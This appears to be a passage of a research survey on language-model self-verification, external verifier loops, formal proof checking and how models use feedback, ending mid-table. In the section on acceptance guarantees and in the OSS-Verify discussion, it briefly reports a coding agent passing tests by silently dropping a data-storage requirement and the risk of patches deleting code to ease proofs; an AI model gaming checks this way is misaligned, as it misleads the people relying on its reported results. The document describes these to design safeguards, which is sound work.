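Kambhampati, one of the researchers behind this experiment, thinks that a problem's complexity is largely irrelevant to how well a language model checks answers to it. He argues that a model does "approximate retrieval": it reconstructs likely text from patterns in its training data, and doesn't search for a solution or test one by following rules. An algorithm benefits when checking takes fewer steps than solving, but there is no reason to expect the same of a system that retrieves its verdicts. On this view, how well a model checks answers should depend on how closely the task resembles its training data.

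The two versions of Blocksworld are a good test of this because their logic is identical and checking a plan takes exactly the same steps in both. Changing the names used in the problem raised GPT-4's false rejection rate from 15.5% to 97.1%. Familiarity with the names can explain this increase, since the complexity didn't change. Graph colouring also fits, because the check is trivial for a program but GPT-4 did it very poorly.

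*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) makes the opposite case. A language model writes one piece at a time, which makes it hard to produce a chain of deductions that is valid from start to finish, but to check a chain it only has to judge whether each step is valid. This is a reason checking could be easier for language models in particular, but it doesn't establish that any given model judges the steps accurately.

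Results from later models are a stronger reply, and some come from Kambhampati's own group. Valmeekam and colleagues describe o1 as an approximate reasoner, in contrast to the approximate retrievers before it. They found that o1-preview solved 97.8% of Blocksworld problems, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier model they tested. On Mystery Blocksworld it solved 52.8%, and no earlier model had reached 5%. These scores measure solving, not checking, but they weaken the reason for thinking that complexity can't matter. But o1-preview's score fell to 37.3% when the experimenters replaced the names with random strings, and it solved 23.6% of ordinary Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 steps.

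In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) tested checking more directly. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the rules of the puzzle and told it to go through its plan one action at a time, checking whether the conditions for each action held and working out the state that followed. If it found the plan faulty, it tried again with the failed plan and its critique in the context. Accuracy on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks rose from 49.8% to 89.3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 68% to 89.5%, while the smaller Gemma-2 27B didn't improve on Blocksworld. With a majority vote over five critiques of each plan, Gemini did almost as well as when a program judged the plans.

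Extra attempts are unlikely to fully explain this gain, since the model had to decide which plan to stop at. The 2026 results on satisfiability problems also suggest that models can check their own answers, since all five models improved by reviewing theirs. But the prompt for Gemini supplied the checking procedure, and Blocksworld was the task on which GPT-4's self-critique had already worked. Anyone who can write out the rules so explicitly can usually write a program that applies them without error, and Kambhampati recommends pairing a model with such programs, in a design he calls LLM-Modulo. The Gemini result is therefore better evidence of what models can do than a reason to stop using such programs.

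### Recognizing facts

There is often no procedure for checking a fact, yet models can recognize many facts that they can't recall. Davidson and colleagues showed this with invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, so that they knew exactly what each model had seen. They trained eight models from four families on paraphrases of each fact, and all eight learned to judge whether a statement of the fact was true before they learned to supply the answer. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models soon lost much of their ability to supply the answers, but their ability to verify them declined more slowly.

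The same pattern appeared in commercial models. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right half the time. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. So if it checks two conflicting scores separately and one is correct, it will accept only the correct one about 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the false one about 2% of the time. Otherwise it will accept both or neither. More reasoning effort didn't meaningfully improve either ability, presumably because thinking longer doesn't supply a missing fact.

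When facts change, a model that checks its own answer may approve one that used to be correct. After Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer when asked but accepted both the old and new answers as true. GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 made a similar mistake with the weekly music charts. They were less likely to reject a song that had held the position in question in a neighbouring week than a random song from the top ten.

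These results seem to conflict with the finding by Lu and colleagues that verification helps little with factual knowledge. The likely reason is that their knowledge tests are multiple-choice, so the model already answers by recognizing the right option, and having it recognize the answer again adds little. Another difference is that Davidson and colleagues made up the wrong scores themselves, whereas in self-review the wrong answer is one that was plausible enough for the model to give.

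### Checking one's own answers and other models' answers

To measure how useful a verifier is, Lu and colleagues imagine a system that resamples until the verifier accepts an answer. Let p be the generator's accuracy, r the verifier's false rejection rate and f its false acceptance rate. A share p(1 − r) of all answers is right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. The proportion of accepted answers that are right, known as the verifier's precision, is therefore

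precision = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f]

They define verifier gain as precision minus p. The gain is positive exactly when 1 − r is greater than f, that is, when the verifier is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. At the error rates that Stechly and colleagues measured, using GPT-4 as the verifier would raise Blocksworld accuracy from 40% to 75% and lower graph-colouring accuracy from 16% to 11%, given unlimited attempts. On the basketball scores, GPT-5.4's accuracy would rise from 50% to 87% if its own wrong guesses were as easy to reject as the wrong scores the researchers made up.

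These figures are optimistic because the formula assumes that all questions are equally hard. If the generator can never solve some questions, the system will eventually accept a wrong answer to each of them. The measure still works well for comparing verifiers. In trials with 144 pairings of generator and verifier, it predicted the actual gains, and the predictions were better with ten attempts than with three.

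Lu and colleagues then compared the gains from having models check their own answers, answers from other models in the same family (such as a larger Llama checking a smaller one), and answers from other families. Self-checking gave the smallest gains and checking across families gave the largest. More accurate models were better verifiers overall, but they were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family. For the strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, the gain from self-checking was close to zero.

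They offer two explanations. One is that models favour answers that resemble their own. Across pairs of models from different families, the verifier accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more similar. The other is that reasoning models have already checked their work by the time they answer. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already caught the errors it can, the remaining ones will mostly be those it can't detect.

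The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of switching families. A strong model that checks other families' answers is often checking weaker models, which make more mistakes, and more obvious ones. Its own remaining errors are mostly on difficult questions, where any verifier would struggle. Different families also make some of the same mistakes. On questions about stock-market closing prices, Davidson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were both wrong more than twice as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

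The evidence is against assuming that a model's checking errors are separate from its solving errors. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that training models on their own verdicts mainly makes them more confident in the solutions they already favour. The largest gains came from adding a round of training with true answers. Without it, models fell further short on open-ended problems, where they struggled to tell plausible but flawed reasoning from correct reasoning.

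### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

Knowing that an answer is wrong doesn't tell a model which step to change. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) separately tested finding mistakes and correcting them, which earlier work had typically combined. The researchers collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to tasks such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects, and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. Human annotators without specialist knowledge agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of five models, correctly located the mistake or correctly reported that there was none for 52.9% of the solutions. When asked to examine each step separately, the models flagged more mistakes in solutions that had none.

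To test correction, the experimenters gave PaLM 2 the true location of its first mistake. They kept the steps before the mistake, sampled a different version of the faulty step, and let the model continue from there. As a control, they repeated the procedure from a random step.

| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers broken, true location | Right answers broken, random location |
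|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Knowing the location roughly doubled the correction rate on most tasks, which supports the view that finding mistakes was a major bottleneck. The title is still too strong, since between 56% and 82% of the wrong answers stayed wrong. The procedure also didn't require PaLM 2 to understand what it had done wrong. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) point out that continuing from a correct beginning requires only the abilities the model used to answer originally.

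Locating an error is hard for a model even when it is given the correct solution. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, asked models to find the first mistake in students' answers to grade-school problems. GPT-4o succeeded 54.5% of the time without the reference solution and 63.6% with it. On harder problems, the figures were 39.3% and 43.7%. The reference often used a different method from the student's, so the model had to work out which steps corresponded. Rewriting the reference to follow the student's approach helped most models. Whether a model could solve a problem was only weakly related to whether it could locate the mistake. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model specialized for mathematics, did worse with the reference than without it.

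Checking is also difficult because an error may become visible only several steps after it occurs. If a model misreads "twice a week" as "twice a day", every later calculation can be correct, and the mistake may go unnoticed until the total comes out absurdly large. Srivatsa and colleagues found that models tended to place misunderstandings of the question much later in the solution than where they occurred. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) reports a milder version of this in a small Qwen model. When the experimenters planted one error in a simple calculation, the model sometimes named the right step and sometimes a later one.

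Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, developed a method for finding the first error in a solution. It checks whether each step follows from the steps before it and supports the next one, then tries repairing the suspect steps to see which repair removes the inconsistency. With Qwen2.5-72B, this located 76.8% of first errors in grade-school mathematics, up from 65.7% when the model read the whole solution once. On medical reasoning, it raised the figure from 27.1% to 38.2%, but the share of error-free solutions that the model accepted as correct fell from 84.9% to 72.4%. With the stronger DeepSeek-V3.2, the method located no more of the mathematical errors than a single reading did.

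All these studies used errors that someone else had made or planted, except in the part of Tyen's experiment where PaLM 2 judged its own solutions. Samanta and colleagues asked eight models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, to locate errors in their own reasoning. The models wrote their solutions one labelled step at a time. An answer key identified the wrong answers, and each model then named its first faulty step and started again from just before it. Depending on the model, 36–90% of these restarts began from reasoning with no errors in it, compared with 17–67% when the model had to quote the faulty passage from the same solution without labelled steps. Restarting from error-free reasoning made a correct answer 2.7 times as likely. (The true locations in this study were themselves estimates, based on the judgements of three Claude models.)

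Models can often locate their own errors once they know that an answer is wrong, and larger models do so more precisely. Without the answer key, the models mainly struggled to tell whether an answer was wrong. Over successive rounds, they caught more of their wrong answers but recognized fewer of the right ones still in the loop. Some of that decline must be a selection effect, because right answers leave the loop as soon as a model recognizes them, and those that remain are the ones it is inclined to reject. Overall, the procedure corrected 10.8% of initially wrong answers and made 3.9% of initially right ones wrong. By the break-even formula, those rates improve accuracy only for a model whose initial accuracy is below about 73%.

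## Agent loops that query an external verifier

A model that reviews its own work has the most trouble with the verdict, that is, with telling whether an answer is wrong at all. In an external feedback loop, something outside the model supplies the verdict. The procedure is short:

1. Give the generator the task and ask for an attempt.
2. Run the verifier on the attempt.
3. If the verifier accepts, return the attempt and stop.
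4. If the budget has run out, stop and report failure.
5. Otherwise, either add the attempt and the verifier's report to the context and ask for a revision, or clear the context and ask the original question again. Go back to step 2.

Any guarantee covers only the answers that leave the loop at step 3. If a system returns its latest draft when the budget runs out, the verifier has just rejected that draft, and the system should at least report the rejection to the user.

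The main design choice, in step 5, is whether to revise the failed program or start again. *Fully Autonomous Programming using Iterative Multi-Agent Debugging with Large Language Models* (Grishina, Liventsev and colleagues, 2025) describes a "near-miss syndrome" in which a generated program closely resembles a correct one but fails its tests because of a small mistake. Revising makes sense for such a program. If the whole approach is wrong, starting again may work better, because a failed draft in the context can draw the model back to the same approach. The paper's system mixes repairs with fresh attempts and ranks the programs to decide which to keep. On one set of programming problems, it outperformed OpenAI's Codex model used without repair.

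### What the check adds to the context

The context starts with the task and any rules that come with it. Each failed round adds the model's draft and the verifier's report on it, which comes from a process the model did not carry out.

Sometimes a verifier reports a fact that the model could not have known. For example, running a program can reveal that it calls a function missing from the user's version of a library, which the model could not discover by rereading the program. In other cases, the model could in principle have worked out everything the verifier reports. A model with the rules of a puzzle in its prompt has all the information it needs to check its answer, and the verifier helps by applying those rules without mistakes. Better models should depend less on verifiers for following rules, but they will still have to run the program to find out what is on the user's computer.

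### A plan with a violated precondition

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, built a loop around VAL, an existing program that checks plans. Their planning problems each consist of a set of starting facts, a goal, and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions are true when its turn comes and the goal is true at the end.

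Suppose that a red block sits on a blue one, that the blue block and an orange one are on the table, and that the goal is to have blue on orange. To pick up a block from the table, the hand must be empty and the block must be clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it. A loop might then go like this:

| Draft | Plan | Validator's report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick up blue; stack blue on orange | Step 1 fails: blue is not clear |
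| 2 | Unstack red from blue; pick up blue; stack blue on orange | Step 2 fails: the hand is not empty |
| 3 | Unstack red from blue; put red on the table; pick up blue; stack blue on orange | Plan valid |

The validator checks a plan by tracking how each action changes the facts. In the second draft, unstacking the red block clears the blue one, which repairs the first draft's fault, but it also leaves the red block in the hand. The validator couldn't report this second fault earlier because the first draft failed before reaching that point. When a validator stops at the first error, a plan with several faults may therefore need several rounds, even if the model repairs each fault perfectly.

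The verifier reports which precondition was violated but not which action would satisfy it. If the message were "put the red block down first", its writer would be doing part of the planning. Valmeekam and colleagues criticize earlier experiments in which a person kept pointing out flaws until the model reached a working plan. They compare the result to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's cues.

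Repeated exchanges with VAL improved the plans in common-sense domains such as Blocksworld. In a later experiment by Stechly and colleagues, Blocksworld was also the task on which pointing out the first error clearly helped GPT-4.

### From Reflexion to LLM-Modulo

Three prompting methods from 2023 made such loops popular. In Reflexion, the model writes a short lesson after a failed attempt, and the software adds the lesson to the context for the next attempt. CRITIC has the model check its answers with tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, then revise them using the results. Self-Debug runs the model's program and returns the outcome to the model, in some versions along with the model's explanation of its code.

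Researchers often cited work of this kind as evidence that models could correct themselves. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) objected that these claims came from two sorts of experiment. Some used tasks such as essay writing, where no formal test could show whether the model's criticism had helped. In others, a simulator or the operating system checked the model's work. Kambhampati and colleagues also thought that the simulated household chores in Reflexion's experiments were too easy to test planning, because the steps of a plan rarely interfered with one another.

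Compilers and test runs are natural verifiers for these loops in programming because they already produce error messages. But a message that a program has failed doesn't explain how to fix it. Pan and colleagues describe a 2023 analysis in which repair brought substantial gains only when expert programmers or GPT-4 wrote the feedback. Weaker models of the time couldn't work out why a test had failed.

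In LLM-Modulo, which Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in place of self-criticism, the language model generates candidate plans and external critics do all the evaluation, each covering a different aspect of the plan. The model receives their objections and generates another candidate. If the critics are sound, every plan the system outputs is correct by the rules they apply, however unreliable the model is.

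The loop can still return an answer only if the model eventually produces a correct candidate, which limits what Kambhampati and colleagues call the system's completeness. GPT-4, given no example plan, solved one of 600 problems in the version of Blocksworld with misleading names, and even a perfect validator can't help much when the model so rarely produces a correct plan.

The critics also need a formal description of the task. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a language model draft it and that experts correct the draft, after which the loop can run without the experts. o1-preview's results on Blocksworld later the same year undermined their view that models cannot plan by themselves. The case for the critics doesn't depend on that view, because even a model that is nearly always right produces some wrong plans, which a validator would catch.

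### What acceptance guarantees

Verifiers differ a great deal in how much their acceptance is worth.

| Verifier | What acceptance establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The theorem follows from the stated axioms and definitions | The theorem may not express what people meant |
| Plan validator | Every action can be performed in order, and the goal is true at the end | The description of the actions may not match the world |
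| Compiler | The program obeys the rules of the language | The program may compute the wrong thing |
| Test suite | The program gave the expected results on the tested inputs | It may fail on any other input |
| Simulator | The action worked in the simulated situation | Reality may differ from the simulation |
| Retrieved document | A source supports the statement | The source may be mistaken or out of date |
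| Another model | The model judged the answer to be right | The judgement may be wrong, at a rate that someone has to measure |

A correctly built proof checker, plan validator or compiler can be sound because it checks every part of a formal specification. A test suite is also sound in a sense, but it checks only that a program gives particular results on particular inputs, which is rarely all that anyone wants. Documents and models provide only evidence, so a system that relies on them can't guarantee that its output is correct.

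Even a sound verifier only establishes that an answer meets the specification, not that it does what the user wanted. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by quietly dropping the requirement to store data, which left a program that passed its tests but was useless. People leave many requirements unstated because they seem too obvious to write down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with such implicit rules, and notes that these bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

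A proof covers far more cases than a test suite, but it too checks only the properties that someone specified. Lorica's example is lean-zip, a compression program written in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. Its developers proved that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original. This property is valuable, but a program that copied its input without compressing it would also have it. The software that a verified program depends on can also fail. In *log who watches the watchers*, kirancodes ran lean-zip on many test inputs and found no memory errors in the proved code, but found one in the Lean runtime, which the proof did not cover.

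Having a model write the specification as well weakens the guarantee further. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize a code base and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but not yet a way to establish that the code is correct, because a proof applies only to the model's formal version of the code. They work for a company that sells formal verification, but their point is sound, because a proof checker cannot detect that the model misunderstood the program when formalizing it.

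### Where the gains come from in program repair

*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (2026) tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 over ten rounds of repair on four sets of Python and Java problems, ranging from short functions to competition tasks. In one condition, the model received only a critique of its latest program. In the other, it also received the full history of its earlier attempts.

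The first repair accounted for 53% of the total gain in the share of tests passed, and the other nine averaged about 5% each. After the first repair, the programs that eventually recovered were already 46 points ahead of those that never did. Part of this gap results from how the programs were grouped, because the recovered group includes some that were already fully repaired by then.

Among programs that never recovered, the model returned the same wrong program on all ten attempts in about 38% of cases when it saw only the critique, and in about 49% when it saw the full history. With only the critique, a repeated program fails the same tests, so the next prompt is much the same as the last, and so is the next program. With the full history, the prompt changes but fills up with copies of the wrong program, which may make another copy more likely. Software can detect a repeated program by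 simple comparison, after which there is little reason to request another revision in the same way.

Including the history did not raise the recovery rate overall, and it lowered the rate by 7.5 percentage points on the competition problems. This casts some doubt on keeping every earlier draft in the context, as methods like Self-Refine do.

In the study, a failed program was 36 times as likely to recover if at least one of the model's other first attempts at the same task had passed. Repair therefore mostly worked on problems that the model could already solve by trying again. A deployed system with the same tests would have less use for those repairs, because it could return the attempt that passed. This is another form of LLM-Modulo's completeness limit, since feedback seldom led a model to a solution that was previously out of its reach.

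How much a loop helps also depends on the type of error and the type of model. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), models usually fixed syntax errors and crashes quickly, but logic errors persisted. This is to be expected, since a compiler points to the faulty line, while a failed test may show only a wrong output. Models without reasoning training levelled off early, but the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini kept improving from round to round, so these loops don't always plateau early.

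### Proving that software cannot crash

Proof checkers suit these loops especially well. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that it hardly matters if a model writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model must try again. The obstacle to formal verification had been the expert labor it required, such as the roughly twenty person-years spent verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel.

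In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem applied the approach to 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the libraries' compiled code and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). People essentially don't need to read them, because a program checks them.

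*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes OSS-Verify, a system that avoids handwritten specifications by using the fuzz harnesses that many libraries already come with. A fuzz harness is a small program that calls the library on random data to see whether it crashes. OSS-Verify compiles the library and its harness into one program, with extra checks that turn memory errors into crashes. It then generates the theorem that the program will end normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude writes a proof, and the proof checker Rocq accepts or rejects it.

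When a bug in the library makes the theorem false, no proof can succeed, so Claude patches the library. The system then generates a new theorem for the patched version, and Claude tries to prove it. This process found hundreds of bugs, including some that random testing is unlikely to find because they appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes.

Unlike a model in an ordinary proof loop, a model that can patch the program could make the theorem easy to prove by removing any code that might crash, much as the agent in Lorica's example removed storage. The developers therefore penalized patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and audited a log of every change.

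Lim and colleagues mainly criticize the specification. Their example is a small library that reads a stream of data in chunks. Its harness opens the stream, reads once and closes it, and OSS-Verify can prove that this never crashes. But the library also allows programs to read more than once. Suppose a program reads 40 bytes of a 64-byte stream and then asks for another 40. The library compares the request with the total size of 64 instead of the remaining 24, so it copies all 40 bytes, including 16 from beyond the end of the data. The proof is correct but doesn't rule out this memory error, because the theorem covers only programs that read once.

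As a remedy, they propose harnesses that turn the input into any legal sequence of calls, so that a proof would cover every program that uses the library properly. They have built such harnesses for 29 libraries and released them as open challenges. Proving them will be harder, because the proof must handle sequences of any length and any state the library keeps between calls.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

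The largest documented proof-checker loop in mathematics concerns Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any integer n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages. In August 2026, Claude produced what Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes as the first complete computer-checked version.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes an eleven-day run in which a team of Claude agents broke the theorem into smaller statements and posted them, with the links between them, on a shared platform. An agent would write a Lean proof of a statement, assuming the statements it directly depended on, and the platform would accept or reject the proof. The final theorem rests on 29,511 of these statements, with about 13 million lines of Lean. People occasionally commented on priorities,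 but they wrote no mathematics and no Lean apart from the one-line statement of the goal.

Claude sometimes had to interpret Lean's error messages. In one file, Lean flagged several lines with the error "Ambiguous term". Claude worked out that the file had opened two parts of Lean's mathematical library that each define something called Gamma, and decided to use the full name of the one it meant.

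When Lean rejected a proof, the proof might be wrong or the statement itself might be false. Lean never accepts a proof of a false statement, but an agent could keep trying to prove one until the budget ran out. So other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone worked on it. Claude approved one lemma that relied on cancelling a multiplication where cancelling isn't allowed. (On a clock face, doubling 3 and doubling 9 both give 6, so the doubling can't be cancelled.) Another agent objected, and Claude rechecked its argument and found the mistake. On the same day, an agent approved a different lemma by general argument, and another agent refuted it by computing a counterexample.

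The reviewing agents made mistakes, but these could only waste effort, because Lean would reject any false lemma in the final proof. Sound verifiers are often too slow or too uninformative to guide every decision, and this arrangement lets a fallible verifier save work without weakening Lean's guarantee.

The platform checked each piece separately, so its acceptance alone could not rule out that two statements relied on each other. The team therefore recompiled everything outside the platform as a single project. This build would fail if any gap remained or if the theorem depended on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Two independent tools then checked the result, and one also confirmed that the proved theorem was exactly the intended one.

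That last check was easy because Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line that any mathematician can read. A software library's intended behavior can't be stated so briefly. When the target is more complex, developers can at least prevent the generator from controlling it. *LeanMarathon* (2026), for example, a system that translates research papers into Lean, takes its target statements from a separate file.

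Some machine-checked results did not come from a loop of this kind. In OpenAI's account of its work on the Navier–Stokes equations, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, agents reached their solution after about 88 hours, and formalizing and verifying that solution in Lean took another 17. Google DeepMind's Aletheia checks and revises its proofs in ordinary language, and according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), it solved four open problems from a collection of 700 posed by Paul Erdős. Models can evidently do original mathematics without feedback from a proof checker, but a reader then has to check the argument or have someone formalize it.

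## How fully models use correct feedback

A sound verifier can settle that an answer is wrong, but the generator still has to write a better one. When a loop fails to fix an answer, either the feedback was poor or the model made no use of good feedback. Let q be the share of wrong answers that get correct, relevant feedback, u the share of those that the model then repairs, and s the share it repairs despite poor feedback. The correction rate is then

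c = qu + (1 − q)s

The model's uptake is u. With q = 0.9, u = 0.5 and s = 0.1, the model repairs 46% of its errors. Perfect feedback would raise this only to 50%, while an uptake of 0.9 would raise it to 82%.

In early work, Madaan and colleagues attributed most of Self-Refine's failures to erroneous feedback and only 6% to a model mishandling good feedback. But the models wrote that feedback themselves, and when much of it is poor, they have few chances to mishandle good feedback. To measure how fully models use correct feedback, an experimenter has to make nearly all of the feedback correct, with q close to 1.

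### Ten rounds with the answer key

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this by showing the answer key to the model that wrote the feedback. When a solver model gets a question wrong, GPT-4.1 mini reads the attempt, the correct answer and, where the dataset has one, the full solution, and explains the mistake. Software blanks out the final answer wherever it appears in the explanation. The solver then tries again with all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them in its context, for up to ten rounds. In one example, a man has 58 golf balls, loses 23, and then loses 2 more. The solver correctly gets 35 after the first loss but then subtracts 2 from 58, and the feedback is that it should have subtracted from 35.

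The solvers were Llama-3.3, two Llama 4 models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The nine tasks were competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), trivia (TriviaQA and PopQA), multiple-choice exams (MMLU, MMLU Pro and GPQA's graduate-level science questions), and five-digit multiplication in ordinary and base-16 arithmetic. For each task, the researchers estimated the accuracy a solver would reach if it used all the feedback. This target accuracy is below 100% where some of the feedback was faulty.

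Accuracy typically rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off below the target. After ten rounds, even the best solvers were still 15–25 points below the target on AIME and 3–8 points below it on GPQA. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the shortfall there is about five to seven problems.

The researchers also gave the Llama solvers two weaker kinds of feedback: a statement only that the answer was wrong, and an explanation the solver wrote itself after seeing the correct answer. The solvers scored higher with better feedback. With GPT-4.1 mini's explanations, Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA, 26.7 and 10.6 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. By the same comparison, Llama-4-Scout gained 33.3 and 13.1 points, and Llama-3.3 gained 26.7 and 6.6.

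Maverick's GPQA score with the bare verdict, about 86%, is odd. With four options per question, simply avoiding the rejected ones would have brought it to 100%. But the solvers often kept returning to the same one or two options. This is unusually clean evidence of poor uptake, because ruling out a rejected option takes no knowledge of science. (The experimenters had set the Llama models' randomness to zero, which makes repetition more likely.)

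### What the persistent errors were

OpenAI's o4-mini sorted the questions that the Claude solvers never got right by the cause of the failure. For Claude 3.7 with extended thinking, it attributed all the AIME failures to the solver not following the feedback, along with 85.7% of those on GPQA, 71.7% on TriviaQA and 62.8% on MMLU Pro. It attributed most of the rest to bad feedback. Two people who labelled a sample agreed with it 96% of the time. Some of these percentages are probably based on very few questions, since six out of seven is 85.7%.

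Jiang, Zhang and colleagues call these failures feedback resistance, a label that covers several kinds of failure. In one problem, the task was to find the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. Llama-4-Scout assumed that the region closer to the centre was a rectangle with sides half as long, and answered 1/4. The feedback was that the region's boundaries are slanted lines, each halfway between the centre and a corner. (Each line cuts a quarter of the rectangle in half, so the answer is 1/2.) When asked whether it had changed its understanding, Scout answered yes and described the slanted boundaries correctly. It then used the half-sized rectangle again and answered 1/4. In more than 95% of cases across the tasks, solvers replied that they understood the feedback, so a model's acknowledgement is no evidence that its next answer will be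 different.

In base-16 multiplication, no solver scored above 20%, even though the feedback supplied the partial products and left out only the final sum. A solver that can't add reliably in base 16 will fail with any feedback that doesn't include the answer, and it seems wrong to call that failure resistance to feedback.

A third example asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, or Green Revolution. Scout answered wheat, citing Norman Borlaug's work. The answer key listed a different crop, and the feedback advised Scout to work out which crop came first but didn't name it. Scout kept its answer, which most histories of the Green Revolution would support. So the measured shortfall includes some cases where the model lacked the skill to use the feedback and others where it may have been right to ignore it.

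### Confidence, copying and attempts at a remedy

Stubborn errors tended to be stable ones. To measure this, the researchers sampled 50 answers to a question, grouped those with the same final answer, and computed the semantic entropy

H = −Σ P(Cᵢ) log P(Cᵢ)

where P(Cᵢ) is the estimated probability of group i. If all 50 samples agree, H is zero. The correction rate rose from near zero at the lowest entropies to 40–80% at higher ones. The researchers conclude that confident models resist correction.

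However, this link arises partly from how confidence was measured. The samples were drawn with the feedback already in the context, so a solver that repeats its wrong answer whatever the feedback counts as confident because of that repetition. A more common measure, the average probability the model gave to each piece of its answer, predicted whether the first answer was right but poorly predicted whether feedback would help.

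Other explanations were weaker. Neither the popularity of a topic nor the length of a calculation reliably predicted which errors would persist. The questions weren't unusually hard either. Of the 29 GPQA questions that at least one of the three Llama solvers never got right, only two went unsolved by all three. Switching to a different model when one gets stuck might therefore help, but the researchers didn't test this.

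Raising the randomness a little each round produced more varied answers but few additional correct ones. Drawing 25 answers, discarding any that the solver had already given, and choosing at random from the rest worked better, but accuracy still fell short of the target.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, offers a possible mechanism for the repetition. He gave six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, a record of a failed tool call and its error message, then measured how likely they were to write the same call again. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% after it. When he replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't indicate success or failure, 83% of the effect remained, so the models were mostly copying text from their context. An instruction not to repeat the call made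 no difference, but replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. The copying weakened as the models got larger, so it may explain much less about models the size of Claude.

### Why the accuracies are not forecasts

Deployed loops shouldn't be expected to match the scores in *Feedback Friction*, because those scores depend on oracle feedback, which never prompts the model to change a right answer. The explanations also draw on a solution that a deployed system wouldn't have, and part of their advantage over a bare "wrong" comes from revealing parts of that solution. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) also treats feedback from known answers as an upper bound that is often unrealistic in practice. But with q close to 1, most of the remaining failures are failures to use the feedback. An ordinary loop can't isolate these, because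 poor feedback causes failures too.

### When a bare "wrong" is nearly enough

These large gains from explanation seem to conflict with the experiment by Stechly and colleagues, in which detailed feedback clearly helped on only one of four tasks. Later results are also mixed. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking solved 68% of a set of planning puzzles with suggestive feedback, the best result of any model. Under a different prompt, its success rate fell steadily as the feedback became more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini reached their best score, 18%, when the system saved their progress and prompted them again. In translation, *Feedback as an Interface* (2026) found that brief feedback harmed revisions less than dense feedback about the same main issue. But when models turned ordinary language into formal specifications, *Feedback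 Makes Perfect* (2026) found that specific feedback beat a generic instruction to try again by 9.6 to 26.5 points.

The most useful comparison includes resampling. Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, gave models up to five attempts at tasks that require specialist knowledge from the prompt, each graded against a list of requirements. They then counted how many of the requirements that the first answer failed were met in the best later one:

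| What the model received | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing (independent attempts) | 36.5% |
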